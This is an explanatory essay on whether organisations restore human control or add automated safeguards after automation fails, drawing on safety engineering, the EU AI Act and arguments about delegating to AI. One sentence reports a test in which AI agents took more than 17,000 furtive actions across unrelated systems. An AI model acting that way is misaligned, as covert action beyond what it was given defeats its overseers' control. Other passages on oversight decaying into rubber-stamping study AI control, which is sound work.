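# After automation fails: do organisations restore human control or add automated safeguards?

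## What counts as human control and what counts as an automated safeguard

Automation is the use of machines to do work or make decisions that people used to handle themselves. Stock exchanges, airlines, hospitals and factories have relied on it for decades. More recently, companies have begun to give office work and programming to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out many steps with little supervision. Delegation, the decision to let a machine take over a task, usually goes well enough that nobody reviews the decision. Sometimes it leads to an automation failure, a harmful event in which the system did the wrong thing or did nothing when it should have acted.

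After automation fails, the system's owner can return the work to people, have someone approve or monitor what the machine does, retrain staff and rewrite the rules, add another automatic check, or take the system out of service. Accident investigators, safety engineers and psychologists have long studied parts of this choice, mostly without AI in mind. It matters more now because one of the better-known arguments about where AI is heading depends on which option owners usually choose.

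### The argument that failures restrain delegation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They grant that people will be constantly tempted to let AI carry out ever larger tasks from end to end. But doing so makes a system harder to understand and steer, and they expect the resulting risks "will act as a natural check against ceding too much control". Market forces would provide most of this check, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using, and regulation would help. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, reportedly the more cautious company, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

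This is an argument about selection, the process by which some practices spread and others disappear because of how the organisations that use them fare. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Firms differ in how much they delegate.
2. Those that delegate too much have more failures, or worse ones.
3. The failures cost them customers, licences or money.
4. They go under or change their ways, and other firms take note.
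5. What spreads is the practice of keeping people in control.

Without such a brake, there is reason to expect organisations to drift towards less human control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies that maintain strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage to those willing to cede control to AI, and might become uncompetitive. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a hypothetical firm whose overseers check the AI's output carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, the firm drops the checks "in the name of efficiency". In that scenario, a failure is one of the few things that could lead the firm to restore them.

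Some people who worry about AI seem to be counting on "warning shots", smaller disasters that bring everyone round. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, reports in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* (2025) that people on her own side keep telling her "we just have to hope for warning shots". She calls this a fantasy. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* rightly sets a demanding standard, under which a warning shot is successful only if it leads to effective action.

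Even if steps 1 to 4 are all true, the argument could fail at step 5, because a firm may draw a different lesson from its disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI system into helping with a bioweapon. The AI companies might reply that the trick worked only because the system was too dumb to notice it, and that the solution is a smarter system. In a less dramatic case, a firm may fit its machine with a better automatic cut-out and keep running it.

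Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of control includes fail-safes and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a preset threshold, so a firm that responds to a failure by adding a better cut-out does not contradict their view. They also see little value in having a person approve every action, because in most settings either that person becomes a rubber stamp or the arrangement loses out to a less safe one. It is fairly easy to believe that failures push firms to control their machines somehow, but it does not follow that failures push firms to keep people in control. Disasters would need to have that second effect to offset the pressure described by Kulveit and colleagues.

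One objection is that the stronger claim asks for too much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules, and that the existential worry begins only when they lose those ways for good. By that standard, a firm that responds to a failure with better automatic checks has given up nothing it cannot take back. That seems right about any single firm. But the ability to take back control offers little reassurance if nobody uses it even after a disaster, and one can look up how often owners do use it.

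### Blame, remedy and what is left of it later

It is easy to run three questions together: what investigators blame, what the owner changes afterwards, and whether the change lasts or pays.

Attribution, an investigation's statement of who or what caused the event, depends a good deal on the investigator. Every cause has a cause of its own, so the investigator has to stop somewhere. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, describe the choice of stopping point as arbitrary, and trace the causes that investigators emphasise to their often unspoken assumptions about how accidents happen. An investigator who stops early finds an operator who did not react, while one who goes a few steps further back may find the manager who decided that a machine should do the job with a single operator watching.

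The term "human error" can hide this difference, especially from a reader who skims a tally of causes. *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026), a commentary in Advisor Perspectives, sums up an OpenAI test in which AI agents took more than 17,000 furtive actions across unrelated systems as "Human failures all around". The people responsible had run the test with the normal safeguards off, supplied the tools and failed to constrain the agents. "Human error" here is a criticism of how people delegated, not of an operator's lapse in attention.

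Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on little, but both pairs suggest that it helps a great deal to know what went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where tracing a crash to a faulty product is fairly easy, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation algorithms do. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies, which retrain a misbehaving model without finding out what happened inside it, with NASA, whose engineers understood the Apollo 1 spacecraft well enough to work out the probable causes of the 1967 fire and rebuild it.

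Knowing the cause does not settle the remedy, though. Investigators often hold the ideal that what you find is what you fix. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2010) examines the factors other than causes that shape investigators' recommendations. Someone then has to carry out a recommendation before anything changes. *Abandoning the Fallacy of a Quick Fix*, a chapter of safety researcher Sidney Dekker's field guide to human error, lists the obvious responses: reprimand the people involved, retrain them, write a procedure, or add "just a little bit more technology". He thinks all four are false fixes. None of them gives anyone back a task that a machine had taken over.

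Sometimes nothing changes after a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted after the COVID pandemic, even though experts had not ruled out a laboratory leak as the pandemic's origin.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners, who agreed almost unanimously that human approval is the default for now. Many also expected this to loosen. One, talking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human". The exception was a defence-surveillance project, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, however much confidence in the system grows. These interviews are indirect evidence at best, because nobody was describing the aftermath of a disaster. But a firm that restores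 human control after a failure could easily think the same way, and the control would then be temporary even if nobody had written that down. Human control that lasts may still be bad for business, since a firm may keep it for years while slowly losing customers because of it.

### Five classes of remedy

Suppose a pharmacy uses a machine to count tablets into bottles, and a customer receives the wrong number of tablets. The owner's possible responses fall into five classes.

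| Class of remedy | At the pharmacy | Restored human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation restored | A pharmacist counts the tablets by hand again | Yes |
| Human approval or supervision added | The machine counts; a pharmacist checks each bottle before it leaves, or watches with the power to stop the machine | Yes |
| Procedural remedy (training, warnings, checklists, rules) | Staff take a refresher course, and a notice reminds them to read the label | No |
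| Automated safeguard (a device or program that blocks, limits or stops an action without waiting for a person) | A scale under the chute holds back any bottle of the wrong weight | No |
| Withdrawal of the system | The pharmacy scraps the machine and buys tablets in sealed packs | No |

A case where the owner scraps the machine and a pharmacist goes back to counting belongs in the first row. Withdrawal covers cases where the task disappears or goes elsewhere. Owners also combine remedies, so any tally has to allow several entries for one failure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a radiology example in which a single oversight scheme has a radiologist override a wrong output, a governance committee limit the AI tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspend it for the affected cases.

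The second row covers a wide range of arrangements, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a good way to divide. A person is "in the loop" when the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and "on the loop" when the process runs to a decision by default but they can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch. The practical test is what happens if the person does nothing. In the pharmacy, the bottle stays on the counter if there is a gate but goes to the customer if there is only a switch. An older scale of levels of automation places the two arrangements next to each other, at level 5 (the computer acts if the human approves) and level 6 (the human has a limited time to veto), as though the second were just slightly more automatic. Baum and Laux think the person's role changes in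 kind between these levels, and the pharmacy example suggests they are right.

The gate and the switch both count as restored human control, though the gate is the clearer case. A manager who reads the machine's log every Friday is harder to classify. Baum and Laux still place such a person on the loop, in a delayed mode. But the manager can only improve the next week's counting, and the division of work does not change, so the Friday review belongs with the procedural remedies in a tally.

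Having a person involved does not guarantee effective control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that approval typically turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and that people who only monitor become less vigilant over time. As summarised in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to their own overreliance on the machine, and step in. The five classes describe only the person's role, so judging how well the person performs it requires separate evidence.

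### Hard cases

A kill switch stops an automated system at once, and it can serve human control or act as an automated safeguard, depending on what triggers it. Most gym treadmills have both kinds. The red button is a piece of engineering, but it serves human supervision because it works only if someone decides to press it. The cord clipped to the runner's shirt is an automated safeguard because it pulls out when the runner falls and stops the belt without anyone making a decision. When a company announces after a failure that it has installed a kill switch, readers need to know what triggers it to tell which kind it is.

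An interlock prevents a dangerous action unless set conditions hold. For example, the interlock in a microwave oven's door stops the oven from running while the door is open. It is automatic, but it can work with a few mechanical switches and no software. An automated safeguard therefore doesn't need software, and an engineer who distrusts software and returns to hardware does not restore human control by doing so.

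Some cars steer themselves on motorways while a dashboard camera tracks whether the driver is looking at the road. The driver still supervises the car, but the manufacturer has added a system that monitors the driver. An accident report could truthfully list this under "improved supervision", even though it gives no one any control they lacked before. The system is an automated safeguard if it slows the car when the driver fails to respond, and closer to a warning if it only chimes.

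Limits that a person sets in advance are more debatable. In an example from Baum and Laux, emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to correct, but a driver who can adjust the trigger distance influences what the car will do. They count this as a form of human involvement, as long as the person can revise the setting later. That is reasonable as an account of responsibility, but it is too broad for sorting remedies. Nearly every automatic limit depends on a choice someone made, so almost nothing would be left in the fourth class. Emergency braking is an automated safeguard because it needs no human input at the moment of danger.

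A bank's fraud software combines human control with an automated safeguard. It holds back a suspicious card payment and texts the customer to ask whether it is genuine. That payment needs the customer's approval, but hundreds of others pass unflagged without any human decision, so people approve only the small share of payments that the software selects.

Adding people does not always add human control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several origins, including aviation, where the person must prevent harm, and machine learning, where people's responses help train the model. A company that responds to a failure by hiring people to label examples for the next version can truthfully say that it has put humans in the loop, even though none of them can stop the system.

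### Why famous cases cannot settle it

Well-known failures are an unreliable guide to what organisations do after a failure, because alarming failures get more attention than routine ones. In a column on AI agents, Patrick McGee (2026) estimated that more than 3,000 people would probably die in car crashes between his writing it on a Sunday and most people reading it the next day, and said that such deaths usually get little notice. Diomidis Spinellis complains in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026) that critics judge delegation to AI "through its most alarming failures" while discounting its benefits.

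He worries about fairness to the technology. The bias is a bigger problem for comparing remedies, because the remedy itself can make a case famous. Suppose that after 1,000 failures, 900 owners add an automated safeguard and 100 bring people back. Journalists cover one in a hundred of the first group, because a new software limit is dull, and one in ten of the second, because a company giving work back to humans makes a headline. The public then hears of nine cases with a safeguard and ten with restored human control, so more than half of the famous cases involve bringing people back, when the true share is a tenth. The bias could also run the other way, for instance if the largest disasters draw in regulators who prefer technical limits. Federal regulators investigated Knight Capital, the trading firm whose software sent out a flood of unintended orders in 2012, but they don't investigate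 a warehouse whose sorting robots malfunction for an afternoon.

Incident databases share some of this problem. *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, is based on a news article, and the explanation of why it counts as a hazard is labelled "AI generated". If entries are typically based on news articles, the monitor will probably miss failures that no journalist covered.

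Famous cases can show that something happens and in what order, but other kinds of evidence are needed to show how often it happens and why, and each has a weakness. Safety engineering has a theory and a doctrine about which remedies should come first, but owners may not follow it. Counts of investigation reports include dull cases as well as dramatic ones and give actual rates of blame and remedy, but only for events that someone decided to investigate. Experiments can hold a failure constant and vary only whether a person or a machine caused it, but their stakes are low and their time horizons short. Detailed case reports record the reasons people gave at the time. Following a single organisation over many years can show whether the people it brought back stayed, but finding out whether keeping them pays requires comparing competitors.

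## Why failures blamed on people can lead to more automation

Safety researchers have a theory of how an automation failure can lead to more automation. Much of it goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about process industries, where operators run something like a chemical reaction from a control room. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Her opening example is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator.

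### The job that remains

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient, and therefore wants to get rid of them. But designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. She could not say how major, because people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them, partly because some kinds of error get reported more readily than others. The operator is also left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about as a job.

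The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over or call for help when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge notes that an expert who has spent a long time just watching may have become a novice again. Operators who ran a plant by hand might also come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no time for this, and the plant is already behaving oddly. Bainbridge expected some of these problems to appear late, because the first people to supervise an automated plant still have skills from running it by hand, which their successors will never acquire.

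Operators may struggle to monitor automation as well as to take over from it. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. That is probably too strong for signals that stand out, but some faults are hard to notice. An alarm can detect faults instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the owner installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

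Bainbridge supported automated safeguards for failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, and wanted the automatic response to be reliable whatever the investment. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she wanted operators to maintain their skills by briefly taking manual control each shift or practising on a simulator. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because operators otherwise switched the process to manual to stay in practice or stay awake.

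### From a missed fault to more automation

Later writers supplied the parts that turn this description of a bad job into a spiral:

1. Automation takes over the routine work.
2. The person who used to do the work now watches the machine.
3. With little practice and little to see, that person misses a rare fault, and an accident follows.
4. Investigators attribute the accident to human error.
5. The owner automates more of the work, so as to rely less on people.
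6. Whoever still watches the machine has even less practice than before, and the cycle starts again.

The first three steps come from Bainbridge. The designer she describes already has the attitude behind step 5, but her paper never shows anyone deciding to automate more because of an accident report.

In *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure* (1999), the safety researchers David Woods and Richard Cook complain that investigations usually stop at the person or group closest to the accident, and that the response is then to protect the system from erratic people. In *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, Dekker calls the belief behind this the Bad Apple Theory, the idea that complex systems would be fine if it weren't for a few unreliable people in them.

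An airliner's near-disaster in the 1980s fits the first four steps well. Barry Strauch, who helped investigate it for the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the case in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). A Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering increasingly hard against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and the plane went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control with seconds to spare and landed safely. Investigators faulted the captain for, among other things, failing to monitor his instruments properly. Strauch observes that they did not address how hard it is to watch an automated system for hours.

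There is less evidence that owners then automate more. Strauch recalls that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the finding of operator error led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators from such systems, but he does not say how many owners acted on this. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA by Woods and Sarter (1998), describes people who see how many aviation mishaps involve human performance and conclude that they should eliminate the human element. Others who see the same statistics want remedial training, or procedures that dictate everything a pilot does. Strauch says that the airline industry typically responds to an error by changing training, procedures or oversight. So blaming human error can lead to more automation, but in aviation these other remedies seem more common.

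*A brief look at the New Look in complex system failure* (Cook, 1999) describes a similar loop, the "Cycle of Error". A finding of human error leads to retraining, sanctions, new rules and new technology, which make the system more complex and brittle, so it later fails in new ways. In this loop, the added complexity is enough to cause the next accident even if the operator gets no worse. An owner could easily have both a worsening operator and a more complex system.

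More automation can in turn make human failures more likely. Strauch quotes the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who calls this the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and to be able to take over. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a similar "deskilling cycle" in office work. Its example is a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and may become less able to notice what a draft has strategically left out.

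### Why a machine is not a spare part

Automation is appealing after a human error because it looks like replacing a worn part with a better one. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, the safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) call the underlying assumption the substitution principle, which holds that a new device has only the effects its designers intended and so can replace a person without changing anything else. They argue that this is generally true only when the parts of a system do not interact, whereas people and machines at work nearly always do.

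A pharmacist who counts tablets by hand also looks at them, and may notice that they are the wrong colour. A machine can count them better, but the pharmacist then loses this chance to notice a wrong colour, although nobody decided to give it up. The pharmacist also has the new task of watching the machine.

Bainbridge came close to addressing this principle, though Hollnagel and Dekker say she did not do so explicitly. Since the 1950s, engineers had divided work between people and machines using lists of what each does best. Bainbridge agreed with earlier critics that this was no longer sufficient, because such lists leave out how people and machines work together.

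### When the spiral makes sense

In this invented example, a machine fails 1,000 times in a million operations. The people monitoring it catch 90% of the failures, and the other 100 end in accidents. The owner then improves the machine until it fails only 10 times in a million operations. The people monitoring it now see so few failures that they catch only half of them, and the other five end in accidents.

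| Per million operations | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine failures | 1,000 | 10 |
| Failures the monitors catch | 900 | 5 |
| Accidents | 100 | 5 |
| Accidents in which a monitor missed the failure | 100 | 5 |

In this example, accidents fell twentyfold even though the monitors became much worse. The accident rate is the machine's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the monitors miss. The failure rate fell by a factor of 100, while the share missed rose by a factor of five, from 10% to 50%. Because that share could have risen at most tenfold, to 100%, any improvement of more than tenfold in the machine's failure rate would have reduced accidents even if the monitors had missed every failure. An owner who responds to failures by automating further is therefore acting rationally in these circumstances.

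This assumes that the owner knows the machine's failure rate, which is hard to measure when failures are rare. It also assumes that accidents don't get much worse as they get rarer. If each of the five remaining accidents did twenty times as much harm as an old one, total harm would not have fallen.

Every accident in the table involves a failure that the monitor missed, because a failure caught in time does not become an accident. An investigator could correctly write in all five of the later reports that the monitor failed to notice the fault. The same would have been true in all 100 of the earlier reports, when the monitors were catching nine failures in ten, and it would still be true if they caught 99 in 100. The share of accidents with a missed failure therefore does not show how good the monitors are. Judging them would also require counting the failures they caught, which never appear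 in accident reports.

An owner who took the five reports at face value might get rid of the monitors. Accidents would then double, to ten per million operations. Retraining the monitors until they caught 90% of faults again would cut accidents to one per million. Making the machine fail a fifth as often would have the same effect, provided the monitors got no worse. Improving the machine may well be cheaper than retraining, because monitors who see only ten faults in a million operations get almost no practice. More automation can therefore be justified even when the reports blaming the monitors are worthless as evidence.

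### Whether better design can break the spiral

Woods and Sarter think "human error" and "over-automation" are both wrong diagnoses, and they don't think blaming the designer instead is an improvement. They see these accidents as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, and want engineers to design the work the two do together.

The diving 747 illustrates their point. An autopilot that silently compensates for a failing engine hides the trouble until the autopilot reaches its limit, and the crew then takes over an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human colleague would have remarked on how much effort it was taking to stay on course. Woods and Sarter want displays that give the crew the same information, by showing when the automation is having difficulty keeping control or nearing the limit of its authority. An alarm alone is not enough, because designers often set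 the threshold too early or too late, and a signal that sounds whenever the automation is active soon becomes a nuisance. If such displays work, they break the spiral at the missed fault, by helping the people who monitor the automation catch more failures without needing more failures to practise on.

In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) disagree among themselves about how closely people and machines should share the work. One argues for haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation steer at the same time and the driver feels the automation's steering as a force on the wheel. Another considers traded control, in which either the driver or the car steers at any given moment, the most promising way to make roads safer. They agree that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in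 simple ones.

Cost may be the bigger obstacle. Woods and Sarter report that when training improves, economic pressure leads people to shorten it and accept the same proficiency as before. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), the research institute Data & Society recommends that organisations using AI agents assign oversight only with the time, training, authority and expertise needed for meaningful intervention. Organisations have to pay for most of this even in years when nothing goes wrong.

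### How the ironies have held up

Bainbridge's paper has remained unusually influential. Strauch found 1,800 scholarly works citing it by November 2016, about three times as many as cited an influential 1980 paper on cockpit automation. He considers the ironies it describes unresolved and expects them to stay that way, because no developer can promise a system without faults and the public will therefore keep demanding a human backup. His examples include three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which the crew failed to monitor an airspeed they believed the automation was controlling.

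Yet Strauch also reports that accidents had become rarer in aviation, oil refining and nuclear power. Two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States when Bainbridge published. When Strauch wrote, the country's last fatal airliner crash had been in 2013. He attributes the improvement partly to more reliable hardware and software, and partly to better procedures, oversight and training. The ironies can persist even while safety improves greatly, as they do with the invented machine above.

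Hollnagel and Dekker extend Bainbridge's complaint to their whole field. They argue that it treats the variability of human performance as a defect to be remedied through training, procedures, design and automation, even though few of these remedies would work without that variability. They cite a study of operating theatres where staff had to complete an elaborate set-up before each heart operation to make a new monitoring system usable. Such work is easy to overlook for the same reason that a successful catch is. Its value is hard to estimate, and Hollnagel and Dekker do not try to measure it.

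None of these writers estimates how often the spiral occurs. Strauch chose his accidents to illustrate Bainbridge's ideas, and his accounts mostly end with the investigators' findings, before the owner decided how to respond.

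## Why safety engineering ranks human safeguards low

An owner deciding how to respond to an automation failure can use the hierarchy of controls, which safety engineers already apply in factories, hospitals and weapons programmes. It ranks safety measures from most to least effective, with those that depend on people's behaviour near the bottom. An engineer who follows it will usually choose to install a better automatic cut-out rather than rely on the operator to be more attentive.

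### One robot, five levels

A widely used version is the *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US government institute that researches workplace safety. Suppose a robot arm that stacks crates in a warehouse hits a worker who has walked up to clear a jam. The warehouse could respond at any of the hierarchy's five levels.

| Level | Response at the warehouse | What has to go right each time |
|---|---|---|
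| Elimination | Suppliers deliver the crates ready-stacked, and the arm goes | Nothing |
| Substitution | A lighter, slower arm that cannot hit hard enough to injure | Nothing, if the new arm really is that gentle |
| Engineering controls | A fence, with an interlock that cuts the power when the gate opens | The interlock has to work |
| Administrative controls | A rule, with training, that workers switch the arm off before they approach | The worker has to remember |
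| Personal protective equipment | A helmet | The worker has to wear it, and it has to absorb the blow |

Engineering controls tend to cost more at first than rules or helmets, but less to run. Administrative controls also include job rotation, rest breaks and slower production lines. NIOSH puts protective equipment last because it works only when people use it correctly and consistently.

On a page archived in 2012, NIOSH presented the hierarchy as a traditional way of choosing controls. NIOSH does not credit anyone with inventing it. Engineers in other fields use similar hierarchies.

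The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, ranks safeguards in this order: eliminating the hazard, altering the design, adding engineered devices, adding warning devices, and finally using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. An older edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, had four steps and also put procedures and training last. The 2012 edition advises against relying on the last group alone where an accident could kill someone or cost $1 million or more. Engineers may record a hazard as "eliminated" only when it can no longer cause an accident, so they can't do so on the basis of training or warnings.

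ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machinery, requires designers to make the machine inherently safe first, then add guards and protective devices, and only then turn to instructions, warnings and training (identical Malaysian edition: Standards Malaysia, *Safety of machinery*, 2012). They may not use instructions to make up for a missing guard.

Hospitals have a version designed for use after an accident. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool*, its categories go back to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. This action hierarchy sorts remedies into three groups:

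- **Stronger:** changes to the building, devices that make the wrong action impossible, and simpler processes.
- **Intermediate:** extra staff, checklists and software changes.
- **Weaker:** training, new policies, warnings and double checks.

A hospital that adds a software check has taken an intermediate action, which ranks below a strong one but above having a second nurse check the first nurse's work. In *Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016), the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends at least one stronger or intermediate action for each root cause. It accepts weaker actions as temporary measures and acknowledges that training is often needed as a supplement.

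### Why a fence beats a good memory

NIOSH ranks the top three levels higher because they control a hazard "without significant human interaction". Such measures work just as well when people are busy, because nobody has to remember them.

Suppose workers approach the robot arm 20 times a day, 250 days a year, or 5,000 times a year. If they remember to switch it off 999 times in 1,000, they still approach a live arm five times a year. A working interlock reduces that to zero. But if the interlock breaks and nobody notices for a five-day week, workers who have come to rely on it will approach a live arm 100 times. An unchecked interlock can therefore be worse than a rule. ISO 12100 addresses this with automatic monitoring, which should detect a fault before anyone next needs the safety function.

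People can also defeat engineering controls, for example by taping down the switch on the gate. NIOSH favours controls that users cannot tamper with and that do not make the work harder. ISO 12100 warns that unreliable guards encourage people to get round them.

This reasoning is persuasive, but the official documents offer little evidence for the ranking. NIOSH's page cites no study comparing the levels, although it points to a database of research on engineering controls. The 2017 version, quoted by the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology, more cautiously called higher controls "potentially more effective and protective"; the current page omits "potentially". ISO 12100 cites experience, which "has shown that even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be violated".

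Research on people who use automated advice provides some evidence for ranking training low. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites studies in which people kept deferring to a machine's wrong answers even after training and explicit instructions to verify them. These studies suggest that training is a weak remedy for this problem, but they do not show that every engineered device works better than every rule. The whole ranking would be hard to test fairly, because owners may save their most expensive controls for their worst hazards. The action hierarchy also labels remedies by type rather than measured effect, so a report full of "strong" recommendations does not prove that anyone became safer.

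### Engineered does not mean automated

Reducing reliance on people does not require automation. A fence, for example, is an engineering control with no sensor, motor or program. ISO 12100 requires a fixed guard of this kind where workers do not need access during normal operation. It also suggests making a gap so narrow that no hand can enter it, or so wide that a hand can pass through safely.

The American military is especially wary of giving software control. Its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires the most thorough checks for programs that control dangerous hardware when no person or other system can safely intervene. If such a program could kill someone, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety tests. They may skip the code analysis if a person or another system must complete each command and there are independent backups.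 The standard treats software separately because the probability that software will fail is "difficult at best" to determine, and engineers cannot take it from historical data as they might for a valve.

ISO 12100 places automation on its top step in one case, the loading and unloading of machines, because automation keeps workers' hands away from moving parts. This makes sense when the worker is the person in danger. When a program replaces a clerk who approves loans, the people at risk are the applicants, and they are as exposed as before. ISO 12100 also warns that even in a factory, automatic feeding devices can create danger when someone has to correct a fault, much as the robot arm did when it jammed.

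The doctrine favours technology more clearly after an accident. MIL-STD-882E instructs programme offices to support investigations of serious accidents by recommending changes to equipment, "especially those that minimize human errors". This is close to the step in Bainbridge's spiral where an owner automates more because a person failed, although a simple guard would satisfy the instruction as well as a computer would.

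### When elimination means giving the work back

Two remedies that both restore human control can sit near opposite ends of the hierarchy of controls. Scrapping a robot arm and having people stack the crates ranks at the top, because it eliminates the hazard of being hit by the arm. Having a person approve the arm's actions ranks near the bottom, with the administrative controls, because it depends on that person's attention.

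Removing the arm may not count as elimination. The warehouse may have bought it because lifting crates was injuring people's backs, and taking it out brings that hazard back. The hierarchy ranks measures against one hazard at a time, so it cannot be used to decide whether being hit by an arm is worse than years of heavy lifting. NIOSH tells employers who make a substitution to compare the new risks with the old, and a warehouse removing the arm needs to make the same comparison.

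In some tasks the comparison favours people. A program that sends out benefit decisions might, after a bad update, wrongly refuse 10,000 claims in an hour. Clerks might make more mistakes per claim, but no clerk could make them that fast. Returning the work to clerks would eliminate the hazard of sudden mass error, though scattered mistakes would remain. The owner would still have to decide whether that was worth slower decisions and a higher wage bill, but the hierarchy gives no reason to dismiss the option.

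But safety engineers seem to have little reason to read the doctrine this way. ISO 12100 is for people designing machines to be "safe for their intended use", so they assume there will be a machine. MIL-STD-882E calls for reducing risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, and removing a system's function would reduce its performance. NIOSH also notes that elimination is often simplest at the design stage and can be among the hardest measures to adopt later. By the time an automated system fails, its owner may have dismissed the people who knew how to do the work.

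Investigators may also define the problem too narrowly. Safety+Health, a trade magazine, describes an accident that injured a worker taking a sample. The investigators focused on training, protective equipment and the sampling station, and may not have asked whether the sample was needed at all. Someone investigating an automation failure can similarly ask how to improve the machine without asking whether a machine should do the job.

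### The law asks for a person anyway

Legislators often require human safeguards, which engineers rank low. For example, Article 22 of the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".

The EU's AI Act sets out in more detail what the human overseers of high-risk systems must be able to do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for some police and border uses. In Baum and Laux's terms, the stop button is a switch and the double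 confirmation is a gate.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit and policing. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The Act conflicts with the engineers' ranking less than one might expect. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those they cannot eliminate, and supply information and, where appropriate, training. VDE, a German technology association, says that Article 9 sets no order of priority and that a European standard, EN 18228, supplies one. But the second measure is for risks that providers cannot eliminate, so elimination must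 come first. Article 14 likewise directs human oversight especially at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so oversight supplements safe design rather than replacing it.

The Act deals less well with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the machine. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, which is close to giving them a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address bias caused by the system's design and the context in which people use it.

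### Can people do the overseeing?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks such laws rest on an assumption lawmakers have not tested. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

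A ban on "solely" automated decisions gives an agency a reason to add someone who approves everything. British regulators have said that Article 22 still covers decisions rubber-stamped in this way, but reviewers with real discretion can also cause problems. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, which increased detention. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust wrong recommendations more.

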